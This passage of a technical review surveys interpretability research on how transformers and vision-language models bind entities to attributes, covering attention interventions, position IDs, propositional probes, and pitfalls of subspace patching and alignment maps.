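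The second intervention, attention lobotomy, cuts the connection between two tokens without changing the other attention weights. Suppose the last token gives "Einstein" a weight of 0.6, "friend" 0.3 and "name" 0.1. An ordinary knockout removes "Einstein" before the softmax, so the other two weights grow to 0.75 and 0.25. Attention lobotomy sets the weight for "Einstein" to zero after the softmax, so the others stay at 0.3 and 0.1. If the model makes an error after the cut, extra attention to the wrong words is less likely to be the cause.

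When the researchers cut the last token off from the name in windows of eight layers, errors were rare in the first half of the model and common in the second, except around layer 24, where they were rare again. So the layers that can fetch the name by themselves are largely the same ones the model normally needs.

He and colleagues then blocked the last token from attending to the name in every layer, but let the surrounding words attend to the name as usual. If those words held a usable copy, the model could still have answered from them. Almost all of its answers were wrong names or not names at all, which is strong evidence against copying forward in these prompts.

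The surrounding words do seem to help the model reproduce the name's exact tokens. When they couldn't attend to the name but the last token could, almost half of the answers still referred to the right person, but in different words, such as "George" for Orwell or "J. R. R. Tolkien" for Tolkien.

In two of the five prompts, many answers were wrong altogether. In one, the model had to pick out the person's name from a list that also included an apple, a mouse and a flute, and it answered "Mouse" instead of "Nobel". In both prompts, the last token now attended much less to the name in late layers. When the researchers restored that attention to its normal strength, almost all the answers referred to the right person again. So the surrounding words help direct the model's attention to the name, but they don't supply the name itself.

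Letting the surrounding words attend to the name in just two adjacent layers (5 and 6, 12 and 13, or 19 and 20) substantially improved exact copying in these two prompts, and layers 5 and 6 helped most. The surrounding words could be passing on a reference, such as a mark that the third word in the list is a person, but He and colleagues didn't test what information they pass on.

Another result also suggests a reference. In a version of the first intervention, the layers outside the window could attend to the name's position, which held the wrong name. The success rate generally rose, especially for late windows, even though the wrong name should have made the right one harder to recover. Early layers may use that position to work out where the name is, which would be useful to later layers whichever name is there.

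The researchers found one case in which nearby words might store the name. They added a short description after it, such as "a physicist" after "Einstein", and again cut off the last token's access to the name. Most answers were still wrong, but clearly more were right than without a description. A wrong description gave no such improvement, and "a human" gave very little. The researchers conclude that a description can store a name if it is true and closely associated with the person. They argue that "a physicist" fits too many people for the model to guess the name. But the description could still make Einstein the most likely guess, and a wrong description would lead to a wrong guess. Counting how often the model names Einstein when the prompt contains only the description would help separate storage from guessing.

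Four of the five prompts contain only one name to retrieve, and the fifth adds three ordinary nouns. None of them requires matching several attributes to different people, so these experiments are better evidence about where a name is stored than about binding. The results are consistent with the low scores that Buzeta and colleagues got from probes in the text-only Qwen models. Repeating the lobotomy on Qwen3-VL-8B, with several coloured shapes, would show whether vision training creates copies that the model can use.

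### Values that move along a chain of assignments

*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) gives the clearest example of a model moving an answer forward before the question appears. The paper describes a 12-layer transformer with 37.8 million parameters, trained on 450,000 small computer programs. Each program has 16 lines that set a variable to either a digit or the value of an earlier variable, and a last line that queries one variable. If a program contains the lines b = 8, q = b and z = q, and the query is z, the network has to follow this chain back to 8 and ignore the other chains. Chains are one to four assignments long.

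The network learned the task in three phases:

| Training steps | Accuracy | What the network does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 800 | About 12 percent | Answers with a digit, but not reliably the right one |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | Up to 56 percent | Mostly answers with the digit from line 1 or line 2 |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | 56 to over 99 percent | Follows the chain |

The shortcut in the second phase works as well as it does because long chains tend to start near the top of a program. Accuracy rose above 90 percent when the answer was on line 1 and to about 65 percent when it was on line 2. Runs from five other random starting points went through the same phases.

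To see how the trained network follows a chain, Wu and colleagues changed the 8 to another digit and patched activations from the changed program into the original, one token and layer at a time. A patch counts as a success if the network then answers with the new digit. They also patched single attention heads. For the program above, the digit moves like this:

| Step | From | To | Main attention heads |
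|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "8" in b = 8 | "b" in q = b | One each in layers 6 and 7 |
| 2 | "b" in q = b | "q" in z = q | One each in layers 7, 8 and 9 |
| 3 | "q" in z = q | "z" in the question | The same as in step 2 |
| 4 | "z" in the question | The colon after it | Three in layer 11 |

The first two steps take place at tokens before the question, so they can't depend on it. The network copies 8 to the line q = b, and from there to z = q, whichever variable the question is about. It also has to do something similar for the chains that turn out to be irrelevant. By the time the network reaches the question, the value of z is already stored in the line that defines z, so it doesn't have to go back to the original 8.

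Each step still needs a lookup, since the model has to find the line that defines b to resolve q = b. Using principal component analysis and linear classifiers, Wu and colleagues identified 10 directions at the right-hand tokens that predict a digit and 26 that predict the name of the variable on the left. Swapping only the digit directions had the intended effect in 92 percent of cases, and swapping only the name directions did in 87 percent. The token "8" in b = 8 thus holds both the value and the name "b", which could serve as the address for the lookup. The model repeats this lexical retrieval along the chain, and each lookup leaves the value at a new position where the next one can find it.

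The network doesn't seem to collect all the values in one place. Probes at the end of each line recovered at most 31 percent of the variables' current values, and the complete list in only 9 percent of cases. These results are still consistent with copying, because patching located the values at the right-hand tokens, not at the line ends.

The route in the table doesn't explain everything the network can do. In chains of four assignments, patching a single token had no clear effect beyond the second right-hand token, so the value may take several paths there. The network also stayed accurate on chains of up to 13 assignments when the answer wasn't near the top, although the traced steps happen one after another between layers 6 and 11, which are too few layers for 13 steps. It may learn to follow several assignments in one step. But if these longer chains were in programs of the usual length,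 the digit had to be on one of the first four lines, so a simple guess could have been right more often than on short chains.

The shortcut for line 1 never disappeared. When a chain of two or more assignments starts there, the network copies the digit straight to the final colon after layer 1 instead of along the chain. The network stayed accurate in programs of 2 to 25 lines when the answer was on line 2 or later, but when it was on line 1, accuracy dropped sharply below 14 lines and above 17. Both routes copy the digit itself, but the chain route depends on the variable's name and the shortcut depends on the digit's place in the program.

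## Spatial addresses in vision-language models

A text mentions items one after another, so a model can use an item's position in that order as its address. A picture of a red square and a blue circle has no such order, so a model that retrieves an object's colour by address has to build the address from something else, most obviously the object's location.

In a vision-language model, a vision encoder splits a picture into small patches, and a projector turns the encoder's output into image tokens. The language model processes these tokens before the question. One object usually covers several patches, so several tokens must share its address. Buzeta and colleagues showed that training on pictures can change how a network retrieves facts from text, but here the facts are in the picture.

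### Describing the object that a caption leaves out

In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) gave Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct pictures of coloured shapes with a caption that described all but one of them. For a picture with an orange and a purple triangle, the prompt might be "There is an orange triangle and a", and the model should continue with "purple triangle". The prompt never mentions the purple triangle, so the model can't find it by matching its name.

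The version that Assouel, Campbell and colleagues (2026) published at ICLR covers seven models from the Qwen and LLaVA families and describes three groups of attention heads. The layers in the table are those of Qwen2-VL:

| Heads | Active at | Layers | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID retrieval | The words "orange triangle" | 12 to 16 | Find the orange triangle in the picture and fetch its position ID |
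| ID selection | The last token | 18 to 19 | Work out the position ID of the object still to be described |
| Feature retrieval | The last token | 20 to 27 | Use this ID to fetch the colour and shape from the object's tokens |

A position ID is a vector that marks where an object is, whatever it looks like. The caption's words retrieve it as a payload, and the last token uses it as a pointer. "Second drink" played a similar dual role in Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

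To find the ID selection heads, the researchers used a second picture in which the two triangles trade places. The purple triangle is on the right in the first picture and on the left in the second, but the prompt is the same and the right answer is "purple" for both. The researchers then inserted a head's output from the second run into the first. If that output is a pointer, it leads to the left, where the first picture has the orange triangle. The model should then become more likely to answer "orange", which is wrong for both pictures. A head that carried the colour itself would still supply "purple", so the answer would not change. For the feature retrieval heads, the researchers kept the positions, changed the purple triangle to pink, and looked for heads that raised the score of "pink".

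The residual stream at the last token changes in the same order. In layer 19 of Qwen2-VL, its vectors cluster by the position of the missing object, while the colours and shapes overlap completely. In layer 27 they cluster by colour and shape, and the positions overlap.

### Editing the position IDs

If the feature retrieval heads match a pointer with an address, the address should appear in the keys of the object's tokens. In the 2025 version, Assouel and colleagues tested this with four objects in a two-by-two grid, each with its own shape and colour, and asked the model for the colour of one shape. Like Feng and Steinhardt, they used average differences to swap two objects' IDs, but they changed only the keys and left the values, which carry the colours, as they were. When they edited layers 21 to 28, the model gave the other object's colour in 93 to 99 percent of cases, depending on which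 two positions were swapped. The edit worked far less well when applied to the layers before 21 or to all layers at once.

In the later version, the same kind of edit was highly effective in all six models the researchers tried. They changed the keys before the rotary step that adds a token's position, so the ID must be part of the token's representation.

Assouel and colleagues also edited the pointer. They made 200 realistic computer-generated pictures of two coloured animals, one on the left and one on the right. They shifted the queries of the feature retrieval heads from one animal's ID to the other's, and did the same to the outputs of the other two groups of heads. This succeeded in more than 79 percent of cases for all three groups in all seven models. These are the best results from the many combinations of edit strength and number of heads they tried. Assouel and colleagues don't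 report shifting queries and keys together, so their results can't be compared with the cancellation that Oh and Demberg found in Gemma2-9B.

The IDs also work across tasks. Five of the models had room to improve when asked for the colour of the object directly above or beside another one. When the researchers added the correct object's ID, as measured on the caption task, to the outputs of the ID selection heads, accuracy rose significantly. This suggests that the models can follow the correct pointer when given it, and that some of their errors come from failing to form it correctly.

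### When objects share colours and shapes

Vision-language models make more binding errors when the objects in a picture share features, as when two colours and two shapes appear in all four combinations. Assouel and colleagues found weaker position information in such pictures, both at the caption's words and at the last token. To test whether this causes the errors, they averaged the outputs of the ID selection heads for each grid position over pictures with distinct objects. They put the average for the correct position into runs on pictures with shared features.

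| Model | Accuracy, distinct objects | Accuracy, shared features | Shared features, imported ID | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 70.3 | 27.5 | 32.1 | 11 percent |
| LLaVA 1.5 13B | 75.0 | 41.2 | 51.6 | 31 percent |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 91.2 | 69.0 | 80.1 | 50 percent |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 89.9 | 51.2 | 62.3 | 29 percent |

The earlier experiment on Qwen2-VL-7B replaced the whole residual stream at the last token in layer 18 and closed about half of the gap. With 16 objects, for example, accuracy rose from 59 to 70 percent, compared with 79 percent for distinct objects.

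Assouel and colleagues conclude that failures of the position IDs cause the binding errors. The table only partly supports this, because most of the gap remains in three of the four models. The imported ID is also always the right one, so it would help whether a model's own ID was faint or was clear but belonged to the wrong object.

*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) examines an earlier step in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When the model had to find a green T, for example, its attention to the other objects went mainly to those that shared the target's color or letter. These objects match half of the query, so the words of the prompt may retrieve a mixture of several objects' IDs, which could explain why the IDs are weaker in these pictures.

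### Place information from the vision encoder

The edits to the keys show that the image tokens hold an address, but they don't show which network put it there. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) looked for the address's source in five models from the Qwen, Gemma and Pixtral families. Their simplest pictures show three coloured squares in a row or column, and the model has to name, for example, the colour of the square to the left of the green one.

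The first experiment used the same kind of patch at the last token as in the story of Bob and Carla. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the patch had no effect up to layer 19. In layers 20 to 22, it made the model name the square in the original picture that was in the same position as the other run's answer. From layer 23 on, it made the model give the other run's answer. All five models showed these three phases.

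Next they trained linear probes on the squares' image tokens, taken after the projector and before the language model's first layer. The probes classified the squares as left, middle or right almost perfectly. They also labeled background tokens above and below the left square as "left", so the position information formed vertical strips in the picture.

To test whether the model uses these strips, Cui and colleagues took a picture with red, green and blue squares from left to right and another with the order reversed. They copied the red square's tokens from the right of the second picture over the red square on the left of the first, and did the same for blue. The squares are still in the order red, green, blue, but the red tokens now carry the information "right" and the blue ones "left". A model that relies on this information should answer "blue" when asked what is to the left of green.

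In Qwen2-VL-7B, copying only the squares' tokens didn't reliably change the answer at any layer. Copying the whole strips did, both at the projector's output and in the language model up to layer 24. So at least part of the address is already present in the language model's input.

This is hard to reconcile with the edits by Assouel and colleagues, who redirected the same model by changing keys only at the objects' own tokens. Their questions named a shape, whereas these are about direction, and the model may use the background only for questions about direction. Editing the keys in the pictures with three squares would test this.

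### What the language model adds

Cui and colleagues then tried to remove the encoder's signal. They replaced each square's tokens with tokens from a picture of a square of the same colour alone in the middle, and the background tokens with tokens from an empty picture. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 100 to 60 percent for squares and to 43 percent for pictures of everyday objects, where guessing would give 33 percent.

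On questions the model still answered correctly, copying only the squares' tokens in layers 11 to 20 now changed the answer. The language model must have added position information to those tokens itself, presumably from their places in its input. The researchers describe this as a secondary mechanism that can serve as a backup.

However, the drop in accuracy doesn't measure exactly how much the model normally depends on the encoder. Every object now carries the information "middle", which could mislead the model instead of just leaving it uninformed; Qwen2-VL-2B scored only 19 percent on everyday objects, well below guessing. Tokens from an empty picture may also keep their own coordinates, so the removal may be incomplete.

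Models also differ in how much of the address comes from the encoder. In Qwen3-VL-8B, copying strips at the projector's output had no effect, but copying them from the language model's layer 1 onwards did. The encoder also feeds information directly into the language model's early layers, so it still seems to be the source. In Pixtral-12B, copying strips worked only in layers 8 to 17, the same layers as after the removal. Pixtral's language model apparently builds the address itself, but not very well, since the full model answered only 55 percent of the questions about squares correctly.

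### A place or a rank

When two animals are side by side, "left" and "first" pick out the same one. Assouel and colleagues separated an object's position in the picture from its position among the other objects by placing groups of four objects in different corners of a three-by-three grid. The object in the centre of the picture was the lower right one of its group in one picture and the upper left one in another. In the Qwen models, the representation at the last token tracked position within the group much more closely than position in the picture. This difference was smaller in the LLaVA models.

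A relative place such as "upper left of four" is close to a two-dimensional ordering ID. These places also seem to have a reading order. When Qwen2-VL-7B listed four objects in a regular grid, it always went row by row from the upper left, though it was less consistent when the objects were scattered. In every case, giving another object the first one's ID changed which object the model listed first.

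The vision encoder holds both the coordinates of each object and its rank in a row. Cui and colleagues shifted a row of three squares so that the same spot held the last square in one version and the first in the other, then trained one probe to identify each square's rank in both versions. A probe that could read only coordinates would have to guess at the shared spot, so it could get at most five cases in six right, or 83 percent. In Gemma-3-4B, whose encoder gives every patch its coordinates at the start, the probe scored 81 percent at layer 0 of the encoder and 99 percent at layer 10, so the encoder also works out each square's rank.

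When the researchers swapped strips between the two versions, the coordinates and the rank predicted different answers, and the models gave substantial probability to both. After the researchers removed the encoder's signal, the models gave almost only the answer predicted by rank. The language model's own address is therefore much like the ordering IDs in text, while the encoder adds a position in the image.

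### Strengthening the signal in photographs

Finally, Cui and colleagues tried to correct errors on photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. A question might be whether the dog is to the left or to the right of the newspaper. An answer counted only if the model got it right with the two options in either order, so guessing would give 25 percent. To strengthen the position signal, they changed every image token $e_t$ to

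$$e_t + \alpha_i\, p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is a probe's direction for a position such as "left" and $\alpha_i$ is the strength. They applied this for all the probe's positions at once, so they didn't need to know where the objects were. In percent, the results were:

| Measure | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen2-VL-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected, best strength for each photograph | 40 | 55 |
| Errors corrected, one strength for all | 27 | 43 |
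| Errors corrected, strength chosen on other photographs | 24 | 35 |
| The same with random directions | 11 | 17 |
| Accuracy on all questions, before | 53 | 60 |
| Accuracy on all questions, after (strength 6) | 54 | 71 |

The first row is an upper bound because it uses whichever strength worked for each photograph. The third and fourth rows pool horizontal and vertical questions and cover only 62 and 52 errors. The last two rows are the most useful because they also count the right answers that the change made wrong. In Gemma-3-4B, the change corrected 23 percent of the errors but made 19 percent of the right answers wrong, so the model hardly improved, while Qwen2-VL-2B clearly improved.

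Directions from left/right questions also corrected 33 percent of Qwen2-VL-2B's errors on above/below questions, close to the 35 percent corrected by directions from above/below questions. This suggests that the two axes share a code for something like "first" and "second".

It's less clear why the change helps. As written, the formula adds the same vector to every image token, so the tokens on the left don't become any more different from those on the right. The comparison with random directions shows that the choice of direction matters, but not that the model answers better because its addresses are easier to tell apart. A more direct test would add the "left" direction only to the object on the left and the "right" direction only to the object on the right.

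## Whether binding stays at each position or becomes an addressing scheme

A vision-language model can retrieve an object's colour by the object's position in the picture, much as Llama-3-70B-Instruct retrieves a drink by its order in the story. Both use an address to find the content, but that doesn't show where the pairing itself is. If Carla fills the cup with coffee in a story, one vector in the model might contain the whole fact, or the fact might exist only as a match between something at "Carla" and something at "coffee".

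### Three places for a pairing

On what we can call the record reading, a single position stores Carla, the cup and the coffee together, and attention only has to select that position. That one vector would contain enough information to work out whose coffee it is. If an experimenter moved the vector into another story, it should carry the whole fact with it, so the model would still connect the coffee with Carla.

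On the match reading, the vector at "coffee" holds the drink and a tag, the vector at "Carla" holds the name and a tag, and the two are paired only because their tags match. The owner can't be read from the vector at "coffee" alone. If that vector were moved into another story, the model should assign the coffee to whoever has the matching tag there.

The keyed-record reading lies between these. The vector at "coffee" holds the drink and keys that the model copied from the positions of Carla and the cup. The vector is nearly a full record if Carla's key is a copy of her name, but if the key is "second person", identifying her requires the rest of the story.

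A keyed record with such a key looks just like a match between tags, but differs in where the tag at "coffee" comes from. In a keyed record, it comes from the token "Carla". On the match reading, the model can tag the two words independently, for instance by counting people and drinks separately. Changing Carla's tag early enough should therefore change the tag at "coffee" if the record is keyed, but not if the model tags the words independently.

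Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, similarly distinguish pointers from identifiers, two terms borrowed from software. With a pointer, one token would carry the position of another. With an identifier, as in a database, two bound tokens would share a label, so their vectors $t_i$ and $t_j$ would satisfy $A t_i \approx A t_j$ for some matrix $A$. They classify the position signal in Llama-7B as a pointer and binding IDs as identifiers. By these definitions, the pointer and address of a lookback form a shared identifier, because both are copies of one reference.

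### The cases compared

| Case | Source position | Querying position before retrieval | Address | Reading favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and countries, LLaMA-30b | Country and binding ID | Not measured | Binding ID | Match or keyed record |
| Lettered options, tulu-13b | Nothing that the answer depends on; the option's word holds the letter | Not measured | Not identified | Record |
| Seven boxes, Llama-7B | Object, probably with its place in the list | The box's place | Probably the place | Match |
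| Grid of relations, Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B | Attribute with entity and relation indices | Both indices | The pair of indices | Match or keyed record |
| Beliefs, Llama-3-70B | Drink with the IDs of person, container and drink | IDs of person and container, then of the drink | The same IDs | Keyed record |
| Twenty groups, by order | Item and place | Place | Place | Match or keyed record |
| Twenty groups, by name | Item and a copy of an earlier name | The name | The copied name | Keyed record |
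| Twenty groups, reflexive | Item and a reference to itself | A copy of this reference | The reference | Keyed record, at the partner's token |
| Swapped boxes, Gemma2-9B | Object and binding ID | The ID that applies after the swap | Binding ID | Match |
| Two lists, small networks | Item with a copied place, colour or shape | The same place, colour or shape | The copy | Keyed record |
| Chains of variables, small network | Digit and variable name, copied from line to line | Name of the queried variable | Probably the name | Keyed record |
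| Objects in pictures, Qwen2-VL | Colour, shape and place | Place | Place | Record |

The record reading fits text poorly, except in the multiple-choice task, where the activations at the option's word also carried its letter. It fits pictures too, but there the model doesn't have to combine colour and shape, because the same patch shows both. When Feng and Steinhardt replaced the activations at "France" with activations at "Italy", the model favoured Rome as Alice's city, even though the new activations came from a text that never mentions Alice. A stronger version of the reading, in which the last token holds the complete state of affairs, also fails. Tang and colleagues found no consistent record of all the boxes at that token in Llama-3.1-70B, and the same is true of the smaller CodeLlama.

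The match and keyed-record readings are harder to tell apart, because most experiments swap tags that already exist. Word order settles the question in the two box tasks, where the object comes before its box's label and so can't hold a key from it.

The evidence for Llama-3-70B instead suggests copying. When Prakash and colleagues changed the IDs of the people and containers without freezing the drinks' tokens, those tokens must have taken on the changed IDs, which wouldn't have happened if the model simply counted drinks. This is compatible with the Llama2-7B results, since Bob and the bottle come before the beer in the story, so the beer's token can copy from them. But counting can also happen where nothing connects the items, as with the scattered objects and boxes in the Llama2-7B study of ordering IDs.

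### Pairings recovered by comparing positions

If pairings depend on matching tags, one should be able to read out the pairings by comparing positions, without asking the model a question. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) did this with Tulu-2-13B, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 2, in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*. Their texts describe two people, each with a country, an occupation and a favourite food.

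Linear probes first identify which name, country, occupation or food a token represents, if any. To find out who lives in Laos, a lookup then picks the name whose activation is most similar to the one at "Laos". It measures the similarity only in a subspace of 50 of the vector's 5,120 dimensions:

$$d(Z_s, Z_t) = Z_s^\top U S^2 U^\top Z_t,$$

where $U$ contains the directions of this subspace and $S$ their weights.

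To find the subspace, the researchers removed the tags and looked for what would restore them. They moved both pairs' tags to the midpoint between them, so that the model could only guess which person lived in which country. Then they pushed the first name's activation in a direction $x$ and the first country's in a direction $y$, with opposite pushes for the second pair, and recorded the average probability $F(x,y)$ of the right answer. Without any push it is 0.5. The matrix they wanted is the mixed second derivative,

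$$H = \nabla_x \nabla_y F.$$

This derivative is zero if the effects of the two pushes simply add. It is nonzero only when the effect of a push at one position depends on the push at the other, as a match between positions requires.

The researchers trained the probes on simple templates and tested them on short stories and Spanish translations of those stories. The score in the table is the number of correct pairings divided by the number of distinct pairings that appear in the probe's list, the true list, or both.

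| Text | Asking the model | Probes | Probes with a random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Short stories | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| Spanish translations | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.29 |

The last column shows how little remains without the match. Suppose a probe identifies all six attributes but assigns both countries to one person, and does the same with the occupations and the foods. Three of its six pairings are right. The probe's list and the correct list then share three of nine distinct pairings, which gives 0.33.

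The probes read only the text, so the tags must be in place before any question is asked. The probes also stayed at 0.99 when the instruction "Always answer the opposite" was placed before the templates, while the model's answers scored 0.49.

With three people, the similarity didn't clearly separate the second from the third. Exchanging the 50 dimensions between those two still swapped their countries, so the subspace contains the relevant tags, but it may also contain directions unrelated to binding.

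These results fit both the match reading and the keyed-record reading. A method that needs only one position often doesn't provide evidence for a full record, though it can appear to. In the story of the nurse and the CEO, Dai and colleagues could decode the right person from the activation at "female" alone, but only as the index 2. Identifying that person as the CEO still requires looking up who came second.

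### Attention always uses addresses

Every attention head retrieves information by matching queries to keys. One could therefore object that any transformer that answers from its text follows pointers, so calling the mechanism a "pointer" doesn't help explain it.

The objection holds for experiments that only show where a head attends or what happens when it is blocked, because copying forward also relies on attention. But the pointer hypothesis also implies two things that could have turned out false: the querying position holds a reference before it holds the content, and the same reference exists separately at the source.

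The patch that yields "beer" in the story of Bob and Carla and the patch with the pointer to cod both test the claim about the querying position, and both results favour a reference. The double swap of binding IDs tests for separate tags on both sides. A similar test succeeded inside the queries and keys of Gemma2-9B but failed in the Llama models, so the objection is stronger for the Llama models.

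The objection also has some force where the reference is just a word. If "Tim" in the question matches a copy of "Tim" beside "tea", describing this as matching by content loses very little. The term "pointer" is more informative when the reference is an order or a place, because such a reference contains nothing about the person or the food and leads to a different answer in a different story.

### Effects that a learned subspace can create

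Many experiments replace only part of a vector, often a part that a training procedure selected because replacing it has the desired effect. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, warn that such a replacement can work through a dormant pathway, one the model doesn't normally use for the task.

Suppose the vector at the colon has two coordinates. The first is −1 when the answer is the second drink and 1 when it is the first drink, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 in every ordinary run, but setting it to 1 would make a later layer switch the answer to the first drink. The original run has (−1, 0) and the other run has (1, 0), so they differ by (2, 0). An experimenter who patches only along the direction (1, 1) adds the part of that difference that lies along it, which is (1, 1), and gets (0, 1). The answer switches to the first drink, so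 the direction looks like the model's pointer. Replacing the whole vector gives (1, 0), and the answer doesn't change.

Patching whole vectors avoids this illusion because it inserts only states that the model reaches by itself. The main evidence on people and countries, beliefs and twenty groups comes from patching whole vectors. Prakash and colleagues got "beer" both with the whole vector and with 20 selected dimensions, so their evidence that the colon holds a pointer doesn't depend on the selection. But the claims that the pointer fits into 20 dimensions and that the rest of the vector contains no strong copy of "coffee" do depend on it. The illusion could also affect the results for the digit and variable-name directions in the network that follows chains, and for the trained subspace for stated and inferred beliefs.

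Feng and colleagues had a related problem when they used distributed alignment search to learn a subspace from texts with two people. Patching the subspace could swap the first two people's tags, but not those of the second and third. Probes using a 50-dimensional subspace of this kind scored 0.35 on the templates, barely above the 0.33 for random directions. Evidently, a subspace can pass the patching test it was trained for and still be nearly useless for identifying which words belong together. This doesn't prove that the subspace used a dormant pathway, since it may have overfitted the two-person texts.

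Makelov and colleagues call for more evidence that the patched subspace is the one the model uses, though they don't reject subspace patching itself. The double swap of binding IDs offers some of that evidence, because its swap vectors are average differences rather than vectors optimised to change the answer.

### Alignments that fit any algorithm

To test whether a network implements an algorithm, researchers have to say which part of the network corresponds to each of the algorithm's variables. They often do so with an alignment map $\phi$, the change of coordinates they apply before a partial swap. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if $\phi$ can be any reversible function, any network can match any algorithm perfectly under fairly weak assumptions.

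One assumption is that different inputs give different activations, and another is that the later layers can produce every output from some activation. If $\phi$ is flexible enough, it can in effect encode which input each activation came from and arrange its coordinates so that each swap leads to an activation with the desired output. The researcher then attributes to the network a computation that $\phi$ performs.

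Sutter and colleagues showed that this also happens in practice, using the GPT-2 task about Mary, John and the drink. With non-linear maps, they reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 percent on untrained language models with random weights. They also aligned the algorithm with the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do the task. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score, so we may learn something from how complex a map has to be that we can't learn from its accuracy.

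Restricting the maps, for instance to linear ones, avoids the problem. The binding experiments stay within that limit because they use projections, fixed differences or whole vectors. A whole-vector patch avoids the objection most clearly because it has no map to fit. The researchers choose only the token, the layer and the answer they predict.

This rules out maps that are too flexible, but two simple algorithms can still predict the same answers. The model would answer "beer" whether the colon holds "first drink" or the approximate position of the word "beer" in the text. Linear maps can also miss part of a pairing if the model stores it in a non-linear form, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow.

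### Roles and fillers

In an older tradition, binding means joining a role to a filler, such as "Carla's drink" to "coffee". A vector symbolic architecture does this with fixed operations on long vectors. One operation binds a role $r$ and a filler $f$ into a new vector $r \otimes f$, addition stores several pairs together, and unbinding uses the role to get the filler back.

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Attention as Binding*, interprets a transformer's queries and keys as roles, its values as fillers, its attention weights as a soft form of unbinding, and its residual stream as the sum that stores the role-filler pairs.

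The comparison would be exact for a simpler kind of attention. If heads used the raw scores as weights, without the softmax, a head's output would be

$$\sum_s v_s\,(k_s \cdot q) = \Big(\sum_s v_s k_s^\top\Big)\, q.$$

The bracket is a single matrix that stores every pairing as a sum of products, and multiplying it by a query unbinds the matching value. With the keys from the earlier example, (1, 0) for beer and (0, 1) for coffee, the query (0, 1) returns exactly the value for coffee. An ordinary transformer never forms this matrix, because the softmax makes each weight depend on all the keys at once, which prevents the rearrangement. It keeps each key and value at its own position, and they are paired only because both are computed from the residual stream at that position.

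So the analogy describes retrieval well but storage less well. The classical scheme stores the bound pair in one vector, as in the record interpretation, whereas a lookback needs a match between two positions.

*Attention as Binding* is a conceptual paper without experiments. It proposes ways to measure how closely a head follows the algebra, such as how well one can recover a filler when several bindings overlap. Dhayalkar expects the analogy to fail when keys are too similar or attention is too diffuse. The blur among the middle groups in lists of twenty looks like such a failure, but ordinary attention would blur in the same way, so the blur doesn't specifically support the algebra.

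Other researchers measured how queries and keys align by order and by name in Llama 3.1-8B, and their results support the part of the analogy about roles. For the rest of the analogy, Wattenberg and Viégas call the evidence from real networks mixed. They cite largely negative results for CLIP, a model that connects images with text, and some positive signs in recurrent networks.

A vision model's summary vector is a better place to look for feature pairs inside one vector, because it must represent the whole image. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) trained probes on this vector in DINOv2-Large to decode which combinations of features were present. Linear probes did worst, while quadratic probes, which can multiply one dimension by another, did almost as well as a deep network. We would expect this result if the vector stores products of features. However, decoding the pairs doesn't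 show that the vision model uses them.

### What a list of features leaves out

Researchers often describe an activation by listing its active features, which they find with sparse autoencoders or other forms of dictionary learning. If a model binds by matching tags, this list can be correct and complete for its position and still not show which attribute belongs to which entity.

In the story of Bob and Carla, the list at "coffee" might contain "coffee", "second person", "second container" and "second drink". If Carla instead filled the bottle with beer first and Bob then filled the cup with coffee, that list would be the same, although the coffee would now be Bob's. The list at another position would change, with "second person" now accompanying "Bob".

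Wattenberg and Viégas anticipated a worse problem, that binding IDs might be effectively random in each text, as long as they lie far enough apart. Dictionary learning would then find no recurring feature for them. They call information that such methods miss "dark matter". Later work on ordering IDs makes this less likely, at least in simple lists. In those lists, the IDs follow an order and lie along a few stable directions, so a dictionary could find a feature for "second", though that feature would still refer to something elsewhere.

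Where the key is a copy of a name, the list at "coffee" could include the owner, but the copy may lie in a different direction from the original. If a layer adds a transformed copy $Ay$ of one token's features to another token's vector $x$, a dictionary of $m$ features can grow to $2m$, with two entries for "Carla". Wattenberg and Viégas call the transformed copies echo features. To read the pairing from the list, a reader has to recognise the second entry as "Carla, from an earlier token" and not treat it as the same as the first.

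Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, tested lists of this kind in three models with 12 to 27 billion parameters. They used the J-lens, which assigns each vocabulary word a direction that, on average, raises that word's score in the output. A few of these words then describe an activation. The test sentences said, for instance, that a doctor treated a nurse or that a nurse treated a doctor, and the researchers used a linear probe on the last token to try to identify a person's role.

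The probe was right 98 to 99 percent of the time when given the full vector, but only 57 to 59 percent of the time when given the part that the 16 best-fitting words describe. Guessing would give 50 percent. Using 16 random directions gave only 59 to 64 percent, so keeping so few directions accounts for much of the drop. The words did no better than random directions, which is more telling than the drop itself.

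A probe trained on two pairs of people, such as doctor and nurse, did worse than chance on a third pair at the same position. So despite the full vector's high score, the last token doesn't seem to hold a general mark for "the one who acts" that this probe could find.

In one of the models, Gemma-3-27B-IT, removing the ten listed directions that were most active at the person's token lowered accuracy on questions about roles from 99 to 74 percent, while removing random directions had almost no effect. So the directions can carry information about who did what, even though the words attached to them don't express it.

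The propositional probes avoid the problem by adding a comparison between positions to the lists. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest applying dictionary learning to the differences between tokens' vectors instead. If two bound tokens carry nearly the same tag, the tag would cancel in the difference, and the absence of a tag would mark the pair as bound.
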